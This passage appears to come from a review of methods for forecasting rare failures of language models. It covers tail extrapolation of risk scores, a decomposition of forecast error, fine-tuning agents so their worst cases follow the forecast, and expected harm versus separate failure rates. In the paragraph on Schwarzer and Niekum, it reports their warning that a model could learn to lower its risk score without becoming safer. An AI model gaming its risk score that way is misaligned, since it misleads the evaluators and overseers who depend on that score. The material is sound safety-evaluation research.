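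If the failures are hard to find, importance sampling is likely to return an estimate of zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes this point about searching for rare inputs, and proposes fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations instead. This avoids the search but requires an assumption about the distribution's shape.

### Forecasts from the highest risk scores

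Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries. They calculate the probability p that each query leads to a given failure, which can be informative even if no failure occurs in testing. They then convert p into a score ψ that rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that log S is a straight line in the upper tail:

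log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. One query in n should then score above −(log n + b)/a. For example, suppose one query in 100 scores above −2.6, where p is about 1.4 in a million, and one in 1,000 scores above −2.1, where p is 0.03%. Each tenfold increase in n then adds 0.5 to the score, so one query in 100,000 should score above −1.1, where p is 5%.

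Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

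The method can work with ten scores because it assumes the shape of the tail. It takes log S to be a straight line, which means ψ has an exponential tail, or a xi of zero, so only the line's position and slope have to be estimated. Even if this assumption is exactly right, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of at least about 30%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and that they did not study changes in the kinds of queries users send. They also report no error bars for their forecasts.

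Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case in which the forecast was consistently too low. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and defined failure as a response that begins with an offensive word. The forecast under-predicted the highest score for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. To explain such errors, they split the difference between the forecast and the highest actual score into three main parts:

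forecast − actual = rank noise + curvature − occupancy

Rank noise arises because the method assigns each of the top scores a fixed rarity, while the true rarity is random. The distribution of this noise is the same for every model, apart from the scale of the tail, and with ten scores the noise makes the forecast too high on average. Curvature makes the line too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. Occupancy is the error from a rare, dangerous kind of input that is missing from the test but present in deployment, and it always makes the forecast too low. For some tails, including Pareto tails, there is also a remainder as large as the rank noise.

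If the test contains no examples of a dangerous kind of input, no method of extrapolating from the other scores can reliably predict it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that its worst scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold (about 8-fold in typical error) in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, and 14-fold (about 4-fold in typical error) for an agent that navigates a grid with traps.

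Schwarzer and Niekum built both settings so that the original forecast would usually fail. On the toxic user prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. In the grid setting, ordinary training to maximize the agent's return reduced the error about as much as their method did. Their training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs, so it is most useful when developers expect to make many later forecasts from small tests. They warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

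### Expected harm or separate rates

These methods mostly estimate how often failures occur, but a cost-benefit decision depends on expected harm. If a company plans ten million interactions, the expected total harm is ten million times the mean harm per interaction, and the company can compare that with the expected benefit. If it has separate rates instead, it has to weight them before it can decide. Suppose one agent causes minor harm in 2% of interactions and severe harm in 0.01%, while another has rates of 1% and 0.02%. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how many minor harms are as bad as one severe harm. A company that chooses without stating this judgement makes it implicitly, and may make it inconsistently.

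Rates also don't show how much harms in the top band differ in size. Two agents can have identical tables even if one's severe failures cost $1 million each and the other's cost $1 billion each. An insurer who set premiums from the tables alone would charge both the same. On this view, the size of the worst failures is the most important thing to know about an agent and should be reported even though it is hard to measure.

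The reply is that evaluators can't base a decision on a number they can't estimate. After a typical test of the one-in-a-million agent, a valid upper limit on mean harm was 300 times too high, while the 95% upper limit on the rate of severe failures was 0.03% and required no assumption about severity. If the tail index is below 1, the mean is infinite for every agent, so evaluators can't use it to rank them. People also disagree about how many dollars are equivalent to an injury, and separate rates let readers apply their own weights.

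Some harms may not be suitable for averaging, because good results in other interactions can't make up for an irreversible failure. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that when losses have a long tail, the tail is what matters and the mean does not summarize it. He compares AI safety with aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, although he doesn't propose that number for AI.

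In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) make a related argument about fine-tuning. They prove that a limit on the average loss of safety still allows severe losses in a sizeable share of cases, and they propose limiting that share directly. For instance, if the average loss is 1, almost 1% of cases can have losses above 100. By Markov's inequality, the share can't be more than 1%, so a limit on the true mean does restrict severe failures, and it restricts the most extreme ones most tightly. In practice, though, evaluators don't know the true mean.

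The two positions are easier to reconcile if we split mean harm at a cap M:

mean harm = mean of capped harm + P(H > M) × average excess over M

In the Pareto example with a cap of 25, mean harm is 2.6 + 0.008 × 50 = 3. Evaluators can put valid intervals on the capped mean and on the rate of exceeding the cap. They usually can't measure the average excess, so they can report it as an explicit assumption, with a range. If they assume it is between 25 and 200, mean harm is between about 2.8 and 4.2, before allowing for sampling error in the other two quantities.

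Evaluators can also calculate how large the average excess over the cap could be before mean harm outweighs the benefit. Suppose each interaction brings a benefit worth 5 in the same units. At the upper ends of the two intervals, the capped mean is 2.66 and 1.0% of harms exceed the cap, so the benefit outweighs mean harm as long as those harms exceed the cap by less than about 230 on average. To judge whether they do, evaluators need evidence from outside the sample, such as enforced spending limits or insurance claims from similar failures.
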